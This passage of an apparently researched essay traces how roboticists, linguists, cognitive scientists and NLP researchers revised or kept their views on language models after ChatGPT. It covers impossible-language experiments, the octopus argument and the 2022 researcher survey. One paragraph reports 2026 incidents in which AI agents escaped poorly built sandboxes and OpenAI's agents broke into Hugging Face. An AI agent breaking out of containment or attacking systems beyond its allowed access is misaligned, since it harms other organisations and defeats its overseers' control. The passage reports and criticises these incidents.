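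Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once directed MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has a different reason for doubt. He argues that when people see a machine do one thing well, they assume it can do everything a person with that skill could do. He also stresses that new technology spreads slowly, because factories and vehicles last for decades and a device must handle rare situations before anyone can rely on it. In January 2018 he published dated predictions about robots, self-driving cars and AI, and he has graded them every New Year since. He gave 2048 as the date for a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog.

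Brooks's forecasts are mainly about machines in the physical world, so a chatbot that wrote well gave him little reason to revise them. That focus also makes them a weaker guide to software, which a company can deliver to millions of customers in a day. In September 2025 he argued that humanoid robots would not become dexterous by learning from videos, because human hands depend on a rich sense of touch. He and LeCun both doubt that language is enough, but LeCun has much more faith in learning by watching.

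Gary Marcus agrees with LeCun about world models but complains that LeCun took years to agree with him. In *Gaslighting and reality in AI*, Marcus recalls saying in 2019 that GPT-2 had no robust model of how events unfold, and that LeCun tried to explain his examples as just a weakness in arithmetic. If Marcus describes the exchange fairly, LeCun became more sceptical of language models. But most of that change had happened by the 2022 interview, so it did not follow ChatGPT.

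Marcus signed the pause letter and LeCun did not, although they had similar opinions of the technology. They differed because Marcus thinks a system can be dangerous without being very intelligent, if companies connect an unreliable one to everything and criminals use it to produce misinformation. Three years after ChatGPT's release, he was still dismissive. In *ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*, he mocked predictions that language models would bring AGI by 2025 and the fear that GPT-5 would kill everyone. Those predictions did fail, but they were among the most extreme of their time. Hinton's and Bengio's predicted ranges began in 2028, so their predictions could not have failed by the end of 2025.

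### LeCun after Meta

LeCun left Meta in November 2025. That June, the company had formed a division to pursue superintelligence, led by Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data company Scale AI. LeCun told the Financial Times that the division's recruits were interested only in language models and that staying had become politically difficult, according to Storyboard18's *Godfather of AI Yann LeCun tells tech industry* (2026). He said his own research had the support of Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive.

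LeCun's new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence or AMI Labs, builds world models. It raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026). He now has a large financial interest in language models reaching a limit. He expected them to reach one long before he had that interest, but changing his mind would cost him more now than in 2023.

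LeCun has made some concessions about what language models can do. In March 2026, he granted that they were becoming "really good at generating code" but denied that they would lead to human-level intelligence at all (The News, *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*). In June, Observer quoted him saying that better language models could be one path forward, though "kind of a slow way". This remark is milder because it implies that they could eventually get there. By July he was again arguing that they were a dead end, according to Dina (2026) in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*.

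LeCun's view of the danger has not changed. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), published on 1 October, reported his response to a series of incidents in which AI agents had got out of control. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. LeCun called the incidents entirely preventable. He said that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed".

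LeCun may be right that better sandboxes would have prevented the incidents. But nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack another company, so if the agents were only doing as they were told, following instructions was not enough to make them safe. Bengio had made a similar point about goals and contracts. LeCun's explanation also weakens his comparison with jet engines, because he has always relied on engineers to make AI safe as they build it, yet he told Forlini that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity.

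## Linguists and cognitive scientists divided over language models

LeCun and Marcus doubted that a machine could learn how the physical world works from text. Linguists had been arguing since the 1950s about whether anyone could learn even grammar from examples alone. Noam Chomsky, the most influential linguist of the past century, held that children are born with a universal grammar, a set of principles that limits which languages they can learn. His opponents thought that a general learner, with nothing specific to language built in, could learn grammar from what it heard. ChatGPT looked like such a learner, and its English was nearly faultless.

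English questions show why built-in structure seemed necessary. To turn "The dog will bark" into a question, a speaker moves "will" to the front. Someone who had heard only short sentences might think the rule was to move the third word, or the first "will". *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones* (Hunter, 2024) reviews the standard counterexamples. "The dog that will chase the cat will bark" becomes "Will the dog that will chase the cat bark?", which moves the second "will", though in other sentences the first one moves. The speaker has to treat "the dog that will chase the cat" as one unit, which linguists call a constituent. Chomsky argued that children hear too little to discover this from examples, so they must start with some built-in structure.

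### Chomsky's case against ChatGPT

Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) published *The False Promise of ChatGPT* in The New York Times on 8 March, six days before OpenAI released GPT-4. They argued that real intelligence explains things, and that an explanation has to rule out possibilities. A person can correctly predict that a dropped apple will fall without understanding gravity, but needs that understanding to explain what could not have happened. They wrote that chatbots rule nothing out and learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". An impossible language is one that no child could acquire naturally, such as one whose grammar depends on counting words.

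If a system learned both kinds equally well, its success with English could not explain why human languages take the forms they do. That is a good argument, but the essay offered little evidence for its premise. It linked to only one experiment, published by Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers in 2020, which used an older type of network.

The essay was also wrong about some of what the models could do. It suggested that they might well misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John will not talk to anyone, but *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (Piantadosi, 2024) notes that current models interpreted the sentence correctly. Watumull had also asked ChatGPT whether it would be moral to make Mars habitable, and the essay called its refusal to take a side "moral indifference". But the essay had just said that ChatGPT's programmers restricted what it could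 contribute on controversial subjects, so the refusal may reflect OpenAI's caution more than a limit of language models.

### Piantadosi's reply and the question of data

Steven Piantadosi, a cognitive scientist at Berkeley, first circulated his paper in March 2023. He mainly argues that nobody built into these models the principles that Chomsky's followers had called necessary, and that the models picked up hierarchical structure while learning to predict text. When Piantadosi asked ChatGPT for ten more sentences like Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", it produced sentences such as "Purple fluffy clouds dream wildly". The structure is right, although he concedes that several of the ten make more sense than they should.

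He also argues that a trained model is a scientific theory of language. Suppose a physicist doesn't know whether gravity weakens with distance *r* or with its square. She can write a formula that covers both,

*F*(*r*, α) = α × 1/*r* + (1 − α) × 1/*r*²

and find the α that best fits her measurements. If α comes out near 0, the data favour the second theory. A language model has billions of parameters in place of α, and Piantadosi thinks that training it amounts to searching through a huge space of possible grammars. But the physicist knows what her α means. He admits that finding out what a language model's parameters mean takes a lot of further research, so the theory may be in there without anyone being able to read it.

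In *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) replied that children become fluent after hearing several orders of magnitude less language than the models train on, which is what Chomsky wanted to explain. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, roughly 3,000 times the 100 million words a child might hear in her first ten years. Kodner, Payne and Heinz also compared studying these models to learn about human language to studying aeroplanes to learn how birds fly.

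Piantadosi says the amount of text language models need is probably their most important limitation as an account of how children learn. He answers that most of the extra text seems to teach the models about the world, and cites research in which models reliably encoded most features of syntax after 10 to 100 million words. If this finding holds up, it removes much of the objection. ChatGPT alone could only show that a learner without a universal grammar can learn English from an enormous amount of text, and children might still rely on a universal grammar. Piantadosi's wording also became slightly more cautious. In his preprint, he claimed that language models undermine "virtually every strong claim" for innateness from Chomsky's school, but he dropped "virtually every" from the published abstract.

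### Testing impossible languages

Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, tested Chomsky's premise directly. They altered English text to make artificial languages and trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on each. In one language they shuffled every sentence at random. In another they shuffled sentences by a fixed rule based on length, so all ten-token sentences had the same new order. In others they reversed all or part of each sentence. In the subtlest, they took the ending off a verb and put a marker four words later, so "He cleans his very messy bookshelf" became "He clean his very messy bookshelf S". In its control language, they put the marker right after the verb.

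They measured learning by perplexity, which for a sentence of *n* tokens is

2^(−(1/*n*) × Σ log₂ *p*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the *i*th token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. They trained five models per language with different random starting points and tested them on 10,000 sentences. The ordinary versions had the lowest perplexity in every group. Random shuffling was the hardest, followed by the fixed shuffles, while the reversed and counting languages were only slightly harder than their controls.

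These results are more informative for languages scrambled by a fixed rule than for randomly shuffled ones. A fixed rule turns each English sentence into exactly one scrambled sentence, so a perfect predictor that knew the rule could predict both equally well, and any difference comes from the learner. Random shuffling makes the text itself less predictable. Ten different words can appear in 3,628,800 orders, so shuffling them can add nearly 22 bits of uncertainty that no learner could remove.

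Kallini and colleagues looked more closely at the counting languages and found that GPT-2 gave the marker a higher probability in the control language. It had learned the natural rule better, but it had also learned to count. When the researchers swapped parts of the network's internal state between a sentence with a singular subject and one with a plural subject, they found that all three versions of the model tracked agreement in much the same way, though the control model learned to do so sooner. GPT-2 therefore learned some languages that linguists consider impossible, but less easily than the control language.

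### What the critics found

Hunter objects that the counting test makes the wrong comparison. In the control language the marker is next to the verb, and in the counting language it is four words away, so GPT-2 may simply do better when related items are close together. Linguists have never claimed that human languages avoid distance. They claim that distant relationships depend on constituents and never on counting. Hunter suggests a fairer rival, in which the marker comes after the verb's object:

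- Counting: "He clean the bookshelf with glee S"
- Constituents: "He clean the bookshelf S with glee"

In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025), Leivada, Montero and colleagues add that Kallini and colleagues' ranking is arbitrary because nobody has a solid theory of which grammars are impossible.

The result may not hold outside English either. In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) trained GPT-2 on nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian, and on six altered versions of each. The real language was easier for the model to learn in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would produce. When the text was completely reversed, the model did no better on the real version for seven of the nine languages. Ziv and colleagues tokenized text differently and used other training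 settings, and they acknowledge that these choices could have affected the results. They reply that a test of human learning biases should not be so sensitive to such choices. That seems right, and it counts against relying on either experiment. Results for reversed English show how unstable the findings are. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) found it much harder for GPT-2 to learn than ordinary English, though with only one training run for each.

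Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, think the original study supports Chomsky. (This is Jeff Mitchell, from the 2020 experiment, not Melanie Mitchell.) They say that only two of its impossible languages were hard for the models to learn, one because it was random and the other because it amounted to a separate scrambled language for every sentence length. The models learned several others almost as easily as English. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, answer that every altered language was harder than English. Most of the differences were real but small, so both descriptions fit the results.

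Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, who also co-authored the 2024 experiment, add that people may not pass this test. In a 2003 brain-imaging study, volunteers learned an impossible variant of Italian about as accurately and as fast as the real language. Linguists who cite the study stress that the real and impossible rules engaged different brain regions, and adults in a laboratory may solve a grammar as they would a puzzle. Even so, the result makes it strange to require that a machine be unable to learn impossible languages.

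Larger models seem to bring the two kinds of language closer together. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, report how much higher a model's perplexity was on each artificial language than on its control:

| Artificial language | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | Qwen 2.5, 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shuffle | 58% | 37% | 17% |
| Marker four words after the verb | 33% | 13% | 1% |
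| Part of sentence reversed | 10% | 7% | 3% |
| Random shuffle | 84% | 92% | 39% |

Jia and colleagues say their findings, which appear to support Chomsky, agree more closely with the theorists. But Llama and Qwen had been trained on a vast amount of ordinary text before the researchers trained them further on the artificial languages. A model already trained on English only has to learn to unscramble it, which is a different task from acquiring a first language. The effect of size is also weaker within one family of models. Qwen's figure for the fixed shuffle stayed around 22% from half a billion to 7 billion parameters and fell only in the largest version.

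Since 2023, both camps have come to put less weight on whether models learn possible and impossible languages equally well. The essay claimed that they do so with "equal facility", but Bowers and Mitchell now think it is enough that models learn some impossible languages easily. Kallini and colleagues originally wrote that equal learning would support Chomsky. Kallini and Potts (2025) say in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* that a mismatch with human learning would be just as valuable as a match, because researchers could then change the model's design, for instance by limiting its memory, and see which changes bring it closer to people. This is a sensible research programme, but it is no longer a strong test of either side's theory.

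### Good at language, uneven at thought

*Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, which Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues first circulated in January 2023, distinguishes formal competence, knowing the rules and patterns of a language, from functional competence, using language to do things in the world. Functional competence draws on reasoning, factual knowledge, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people. The distinction comes from neuroscience. Some people with severe damage to the brain's language areas can hardly produce or follow a sentence but can still do arithmetic and reason about causes.

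On this view, ChatGPT had nearly mastered formal competence but was uneven at the rest. People who assume that a fluent speaker must be a good thinker will overrate it. The opposite mistake is to conclude from its bad reasoning that it hasn't learned language. Chomsky and his co-authors come close to this when they infer its "linguistic incompetence" from its failure to explain things. But the two kinds of competence are hard to separate even in ordinary grammar. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large", working out what "it" refers to requires knowledge of objects.

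Melanie Mitchell, who argued on LeCun's side in the Munk Debate, wrote about the same difficulty with David Krakauer, the president of the Santa Fe Institute, in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2023). They connect human understanding with concepts, compact mental models that let a person explain causes and deal with new situations. Good test scores do not necessarily show that a program has such concepts. In one test, a program had to choose the statement that made an argument work, and a language model called BERT did nearly as well as people. Researchers then found that words such as "not" were clues to many of the answers. When they removed these clues, BERT did no better than guessing.

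Mitchell and Krakauer suggested that large statistical models may have a different kind of understanding, suited to problems that depend most on a large store of recorded knowledge, while people do better when they have few examples and must work out causes. Their position is more open than Chomsky's. It also makes it harder to say what evidence would show that a machine understands as humans do.

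Mitchell has tried to find such evidence with the letter puzzles she once worked on with Hofstadter. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 matched or beat students on several kinds of analogy, including these puzzles. Martha Lewis and Mitchell then rearranged the alphabet, so that the letter after A might be K. People still did well, but the GPT models did much worse. Webb and his colleagues replied that GPT-4 could solve the altered puzzles if allowed to run code to count positions in the new alphabet. The models may therefore have struggled more with counting than with analogy, although people can solve the puzzles without running code.

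### What Sam thinks is in the bag

The most public quarrel over understanding was about theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. Psychologists test it in children with stories about characters who have false beliefs. In February 2023 Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, posted a paper suggesting that the ability "may have spontaneously emerged" in language models. The January 2022 version of GPT-3 solved 70% of his tasks, about as many as a seven-year-old, and the November 2022 version solved 93%, about as many as a nine-year-old.

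In one of his stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside, but she reads the label. When given sentences to complete, the model correctly continued that the bag was full of popcorn, and gave a 99% probability to "chocolate" as what Sam believed was inside.

Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, replied within weeks with a version in which the bag is transparent plastic, so Sam can see the popcorn. The model still gave "chocolate" a probability of about 95%. It made similar mistakes when Sam could not read and when she had filled the bag herself. Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a high average score, because someone who understands why Sam is mistaken in the original story will also notice when she has no reason to be.

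Kosinski made his test much stricter before publishing it in a journal in 2024. Each of his 40 tasks now had eight versions, including ones in which the person knew the truth, and a model had to get all eight right to pass. The November 2022 model passed 20% of the tasks. It would have passed 56% (0.93⁸) if it had a 93% chance of getting each version right, independently of the others. Its lower score suggests that it often gave the false-belief answer even when the story involved no false belief, as Ullman's examples had indicated. GPT-4 passed 75%, which Kosinski compared to the performance of a six-year-old.

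So Ullman was right about the model that had caused the excitement, but within months a newer one had overcome much of the problem. Other studies also found mixed results. In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues compared models with 1,907 people, and GPT-4 did at least as well as the people at understanding false beliefs and hints. It did badly at recognising when somebody had accidentally said something tactless, apparently because it avoided stating a conclusion about what the speaker knew.

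SimpleToM, a test that Yuling Gu and colleagues published the same year, measured whether models could use what they had inferred about a person's knowledge. In one story, Mary picks up a closed tin of crisps that has gone mouldy inside and walks to the till. OpenAI's GPT-4o nearly always answered correctly that characters like Mary did not know about the problem. But it correctly predicted what they would do next only about half the time, and correctly judged whether their behaviour was reasonable about 15% of the time. A model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering did far better on both questions.

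Newer models also correctly answer some of the linguists' trick questions. One asks whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical if "glart" can be a noun for a kind of alien or a verb meaning "to please". Futrell and Mahowald found that Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, gave the intended answer, with the caveat that the answer depended on how the invented verb worked. They stress that a single prompt proves little, but they were unsure how to answer the question themselves.

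### Old positions and new systems

Few people in these disputes changed a belief they had held before ChatGPT. Chomsky had already dismissed GPT-3 in a discussion with Marcus, saying that "its only achievement is to use up a lot of California's energy". Piantadosi calculates that training such a model takes about 1/750 of the electricity the state generates in a day. Bowers and Mitchell made their case against neural networks as models of human learning in 2020. Piantadosi was on the other side of an argument that also predated ChatGPT, and the chatbots made him more confident in his position. He presents today's models as a victory for the psychologist Jeffrey Elman, who trained a small network to predict words in 1990.

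Futrell and Mahowald write that someone who believed in neural networks in the 1980s could look at language models and think, "I knew it could work!" They find it harder to imagine a follower of Chomsky thinking that. They think the evidence should move people somewhat towards the neural network camp, but they still regard linguistic theory as the best available description of what speakers know.

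Chomsky's followers showed a few signs of changing their minds. Chesi (2025), in *Is it the end of (generative) linguistics as we know it?*, calls Piantadosi's attack "ruthless" but says that generative linguists, as members of Chomsky's school are known, deserve it. He accepts that there is evidence against the claim that children hear too little to learn grammar without some innate knowledge of it, and he wants the school to reform itself. These concessions are about a scientific theory and are not evidence of when he expects human-level AI or whether he fears it.

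Among cognitive scientists, Hofstadter changed his mind most clearly, and he had based his view on what machines could not do. Chomsky's theory is about how children learn language, so even a perfect chatbot would contradict it only if it had learned in conditions similar to a child's. Melanie Mitchell, like Hofstadter, had doubts about machines, but hers depended on whether a system could handle unfamiliar problems, and in 2023 GPT-4 still failed many of the puzzles she gave it.

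## Natural language processing researchers whose problems were suddenly solved

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, had more to lose from language models than Chomsky did. Many had spent years building programs to translate, summarise or classify text, and a general model could now do much of this on request. Quanta Magazine interviewed 19 current and former NLP researchers for an oral history published in April 2025. Some were shocked when they first tried GPT-3 in 2020, and others only after ChatGPT came out.

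These are memories, some about five years old, and the magazine edited them for length and clarity. The writer explains in Curious For Living's *I wrote an oral history of how LLMs ate NLP, AMA* (2025) that the story was meant to be about "the personal stuff", not findings. Two other groups of researchers collected opinions closer to the events, one in a survey in mid-2022 and the other in interviews that began the month ChatGPT came out.

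### One model for each task

Before 2020, NLP was largely a collection of separate problems, each with its own datasets, specialists and models. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) traces how this came about through interviews with 26 researchers. The oldest remembered a small community that judged programs by whether a demonstration impressed people. In 1993 the Penn Treebank, a collection of sentences annotated with their grammar, gave researchers a shared test, or benchmark, and they began competing for the best score. DARPA, the American defence research agency, later made funding depend on such scores. One interviewee recalled that the field spent about 20 years getting better at part-of-speech tagging, which means labelling each word as a noun, a verb and so on.

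Sentiment classification shows what the work involved. The program has to decide whether a sentence, perhaps from a film review, is positive or negative. A team would first have people label thousands of sentences. A simple classifier then counted how often each word occurred in a sentence, *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, and computed

score = *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *b*

Training set the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that positive sentences tended to score above zero. Suppose *b* is zero, "boring" has a weight of −2 and "never" a weight of −0.5. The phrase "never boring" then scores −2.5, although it is praise. Researchers could fix this by counting pairs of words or having another program work out the grammar first, and each fix might be enough for a paper. A classifier for film reviews still couldn't summarise them, and might do badly on restaurant reviews.

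Google's BERT, released in October 2018, made this easier, because researchers could start from a network that had already learned from general text. Gururaja and colleagues found that almost 47% of the papers published in the field's main archive in 2021 cited BERT. But each task still needed its own labelled data and round of training.

With GPT-3, a researcher could skip both. She could type the review, add "The sentiment of this review is", and compare two probabilities:

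*P*("positive" | prompt) and *P*("negative" | prompt)

If a researcher typed "Translate this review into French", GPT-3 would attempt a translation. The results were not always better than a specialised model's, but she could get them in a minute. One researcher interviewed by Gururaja and colleagues named 2020 as the year "classification was solved".

### Trying to catch GPT-3 out

Christopher Potts, who chairs the linguistics department at Stanford and later worked with Kallini on impossible languages, told Quanta that he set out to show that GPT-3 had only memorised things. Somebody in his group had early access, and he planned to ask it logic questions that he expected it to fail. He tried repeatedly, then had to admit to the group that it was "much more than a party trick". Potts had tested his own prediction and found it wrong. That makes his change of mind one of the clearest responses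 in this story to evidence of what a model could do, though it would be clearer still if he had published the questions at the time.

Christopher Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, gave GPT-3 the problems his recent doctoral students had written dissertations about. He thought he could now reproduce in a month what had taken a student five years, and he called the experience a "career-existential crisis". Yejin Choi, who studies common sense in machines, recalls that GPT-2's common-sense knowledge was close to useless and GPT-3's was about two-thirds good, which she found exciting even though the model was "still broken".

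Ray Mooney, who directs the AI laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin, changed his mind only about what the transformer could do. He thought it was the wrong way to process language when it first appeared, and he still thinks so. But he had not realised that a "very conceptually wrong model" could do amazing things if trained on enough data.

### The octopus on the cable

Researchers also disagreed about whether such models understood anything. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, had grown tired of arguing about this on Twitter, and she and Alexander Koller wrote an academic paper to end the argument, but she told Quanta that the argument continued.

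Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. Form is the observable part of language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and the intentions speakers could use them to convey, and understanding as working out the intention from the expression. When someone says "Open the window!", the intention is about an actual window, but a text predictor receives only the words.

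Their thought experiment has two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never been on land, but it is excellent at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It manages small talk, but when A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how well it works, the octopus can only send a vague, encouraging reply. Then a bear chases A, who has two sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus cannot help because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is. Bender and Koller say that listening for longer would make no difference, because people keep finding new things to talk about.

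Julian Michael, then a doctoral student, wrote the main reply, *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020). He argues that text may contain nearly all of the structure of meaning, so that a learner needs only a small "toehold" in the world to get the rest. Suppose the octopus has learned from the messages where every colour word lies on three scales (light to dark, warm to cool, and saturated to washed out), but not what any of those words refer to. It then visits A, who shows it an example of each of the six extremes. The octopus can now pick out something lavender without ever having been shown lavender. Michael says it learned the word partly underwater and partly on land. If six examples are enough for hundreds of colour words, the part of meaning missing from text could be quite small.

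Bender and Koller also argued that a model trained on all the Java programs on GitHub could not learn what any program does when it runs. They conceded that many programs come with tests stating the correct output for a given input, but thought that a human developer would have to equip the model to recognise them. Michael replied that a model trained to predict the next token will come across half-written tests anyway, and that it can only complete them reliably by working out what the program does.

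Bender and Koller made one testable prediction in their paper. They gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals", got back seven, six, ten, five and an irrelevant story, and suggested that the problem was beyond "any pure LM". By the time they presented the paper in July 2020, GPT-3 was available, and Michael reports that the blogger Gwern Branwen got correct arithmetic from it and, after some coaxing, passable advice about bears. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, a guide to teaching the debate, argues that the prediction failed because they neglected how learners build theories. Astronomers observed lights in the sky and worked out how the planets move, partly by preferring simple explanations, and an octopus might do the same with messages.

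Michael did not think the GPT-3 results settled much. Bender and Koller had offered the octopus as an illustration. Their only claim about its behaviour was that some test would eventually expose its lack of understanding, and passing other tests cannot disprove that. Michael also agreed with them that fluent text is poor evidence of understanding, and that nothing makes a language model distinguish true statements from things people often write. Their claim about meaning is close to true by definition, since they define meaning as a relation between words and something else, and a learner given only words cannot have all of that relation. The claim is much less useful for predicting what such a learner will be able to do.

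ChatGPT is a poor test of Bender and Koller's argument, which covered only systems trained purely to predict text. They accepted that further training on other kinds of data could teach some meaning. OpenAI's contractors had ranked answers by how well they met a user's request, and those rankings arguably gave the model some information about what speakers intend.

Philosophers and cognitive scientists have since challenged the definition itself. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that a concept gets much of its meaning from its relations to other concepts. This is plausible for abstract concepts such as "prime number". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises two more replies. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that models may inherit reference from the people whose text they learn from,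 as a student can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him. Ellie Pavlick, whom Quanta also interviewed, wants researchers to settle the matter by examining the models' internals.

### The survey of summer 2022

The quarrel widened in 2021, when Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues published "Stochastic Parrots", a paper on the harms of ever larger models. Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India thought some of its points were good but disliked how the whole field lined up for or against it. Kallini, then an undergraduate, admired people on both sides and did not know which to join.

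In May and June 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed the field for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman et al., 2022). They asked people whether they agreed with a series of controversial statements, then how many of their colleagues they thought would agree. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. The published results cover only these 327, about 5% of all researchers who met that publication threshold.

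| Statement, in brief | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% | 49% |

The gap on scaling was the largest in the survey. Respondents guessed by choosing one of five ranges, and the researchers averaged the midpoints, so 47% is approximate. But the average would have been 10% if everyone had correctly chosen the lowest range, so rounding cannot explain much of the difference. Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion of scaling did not reflect what most researchers thought, perhaps because enthusiasts spoke up more.

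The 17% agreed that existing techniques, given all the computing power and data that might exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem. Somebody who expected scaling to solve nine problems in ten would have had to disagree, so the figure doesn't measure how many expected larger models to do well. In the same survey, 57% agreed that recent work on large models was a significant step towards AGI. But half thought that explicit representations of linguistic structure would be necessary for some important problems, which is hard to reconcile with the direction the field had taken since BERT.

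Six months before ChatGPT, 36% of respondents also agreed that decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Someone who put the probability at only 2% might have agreed that it was plausible. On the other hand, some respondents objected that nuclear war was too extreme a comparison and said they would have agreed to a milder statement. The sample was also skewed towards Americans and Twitter users.

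### "Is this going to be the last NLP conference?"

Liam Dugan, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, read the survey on his phone at his first conference and thought, "They sound like nutcases." He told Quanta that he saw the people who believed scaling would lead to general intelligence as completely crazy, and that he brushed them off until ChatGPT came out. He recalls the organisers giving out much of the survey at the conference, but his memory is not perfect, as only 3% of respondents told Michael and colleagues they had heard about it from advertising there.

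Dugan had already amazed people by showing them GPT-3 on his laptop, so ChatGPT cannot have been his first evidence that language models were powerful. He may have concluded from it that they would keep getting better, though he does not name anything it did that GPT-3 could not. Callison-Burch had not predicted ChatGPT either, but he felt prepared for it because he had already had his crisis over GPT-3.

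EMNLP, one of the field's leading conferences, took place about a week after ChatGPT's release. Iz Beltagy, of the Allen Institute for AI, remembers somebody asking whether it would be the last NLP conference, and people in the corridors asking one another what was left to work on. He says many of the problems researchers had been working on "just disappeared" in a day. This exaggerates how suddenly the technology changed, since GPT-3 had been able to attempt most of the same tasks for over two years. It is more believable as a description of when researchers stopped thinking they could ignore the technology. Sam Bowman, who had come to believe in scaling years earlier while checking benchmark results, says that until then many colleagues had frowned on papers mainly about GPT-3 because it was a private product.

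People early in their careers felt the consequences quickly. Nazneen Rajani, who worked at Hugging Face, says her manager called her a few days after she spoke at EMNLP. The company had fired some of its research team, and he advised those who remained to either build large models or train them to follow instructions. Doctoral students formed support groups. Dugan says that students ahead of him had to change direction sharply, because some of their topics now amounted to running a language model and reporting the result. Nobody he knew quit, but some became cynical and stopped trying very hard.

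### What was left to work on

Saphra, Fleisig and colleagues (2024), in *First Tragedy, then Parse*, told researchers in this "existential crisis" that the field had been through something similar in 2005, when large n-gram models arrived in machine translation. An n-gram model is a table of how often short sequences of words occur in a collection of text. If "cup of" appears 1,000 times and "cup of tea" 300 times, the model gives "tea" a 30% chance of coming next. Translation programs used these probabilities to choose the most natural of several possible translations, and more text made the probabilities more accurate, so the companies with the most text and computers had an advantage that universities could not match. One of Gururaja and colleagues' interviewees remembered that everybody knew Google's system was better because it used the entire internet, and that reviewers did not expect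 anyone else to equal it.

Saphra and colleagues conclude that such gaps in scale are temporary and that researchers can help close them, though they caution that history does not always repeat. They add that many applications still lack data, that nobody has a good way to evaluate models realistically, and that there is room for speculative ideas. The comparison is reassuring about universities' prospects, and the Allen Institute released an openly documented language model, OLMo, in 2024. It is less reassuring about research topics. An n-gram model could make a translation more fluent but could not classify a review or answer a question about it, so researchers on other tasks could carry on as before, whereas in 2022 many of them lost their topics at once.

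Gururaja and colleagues' interviewees also described earlier cycles, in which researchers rushed to apply a breakthrough method to every task they could find, then studied its flaws and looked for alternatives once the easy results ran out. Most saw the new work on writing prompts as part of such a rush and thought little of it. Some called scaling an obvious recipe, while a minority thought it was producing abilities that earlier efforts had not. The interviews took place between November 2022 and May 2023, so they are better evidence of the mood at the time than what people told Quanta two years later. But Gururaja and colleagues interviewed only people with at least three publications, so they missed students who had given up before publishing much.

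When the interviewers asked what it meant to "solve" a problem, most of the researchers became more careful and said that a program can solve a dataset but rarely the problem behind it. For example, Bali said that after ChatGPT, many people in India planned to have a model work in English and then translate its output. But a mathematics question about dividing a key lime pie can be translated into correct Hindi and still puzzle a child who has never heard of the dessert. Bali became more interested in how to fix that.

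Anna Rogers, of the IT University of Copenhagen, says she is not worried because she doesn't think "Language is done", which she considers the only reason to be upset. She also denies that large language models were a paradigm shift, because researchers had been applying what models learned from general text to other tasks since about 2013. She did change her plans after GPT-3. She had been thinking about making another benchmark, but decided that testing whether a company's model could do something was "product testing for free". Bender went further and called the shift to chatbots a dead end.

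Others moved towards evaluating the models. Choi showed in late 2023 that the latest GPT models, which seemed good at multiplication, became very bad at it with three- or four-digit numbers. She said some people reacted almost as if she had "hurt their baby". She thought the work was important but did not want to be known only for finding faults, and has since turned to other problems. Bowman joined Anthropic. Michael, who had defended text-only learning in 2020 and run the survey in 2022, went to the data company Scale AI to lead work on safety, evaluation and alignment (making AI systems do what people intend).

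### A career crisis and a fear of AI

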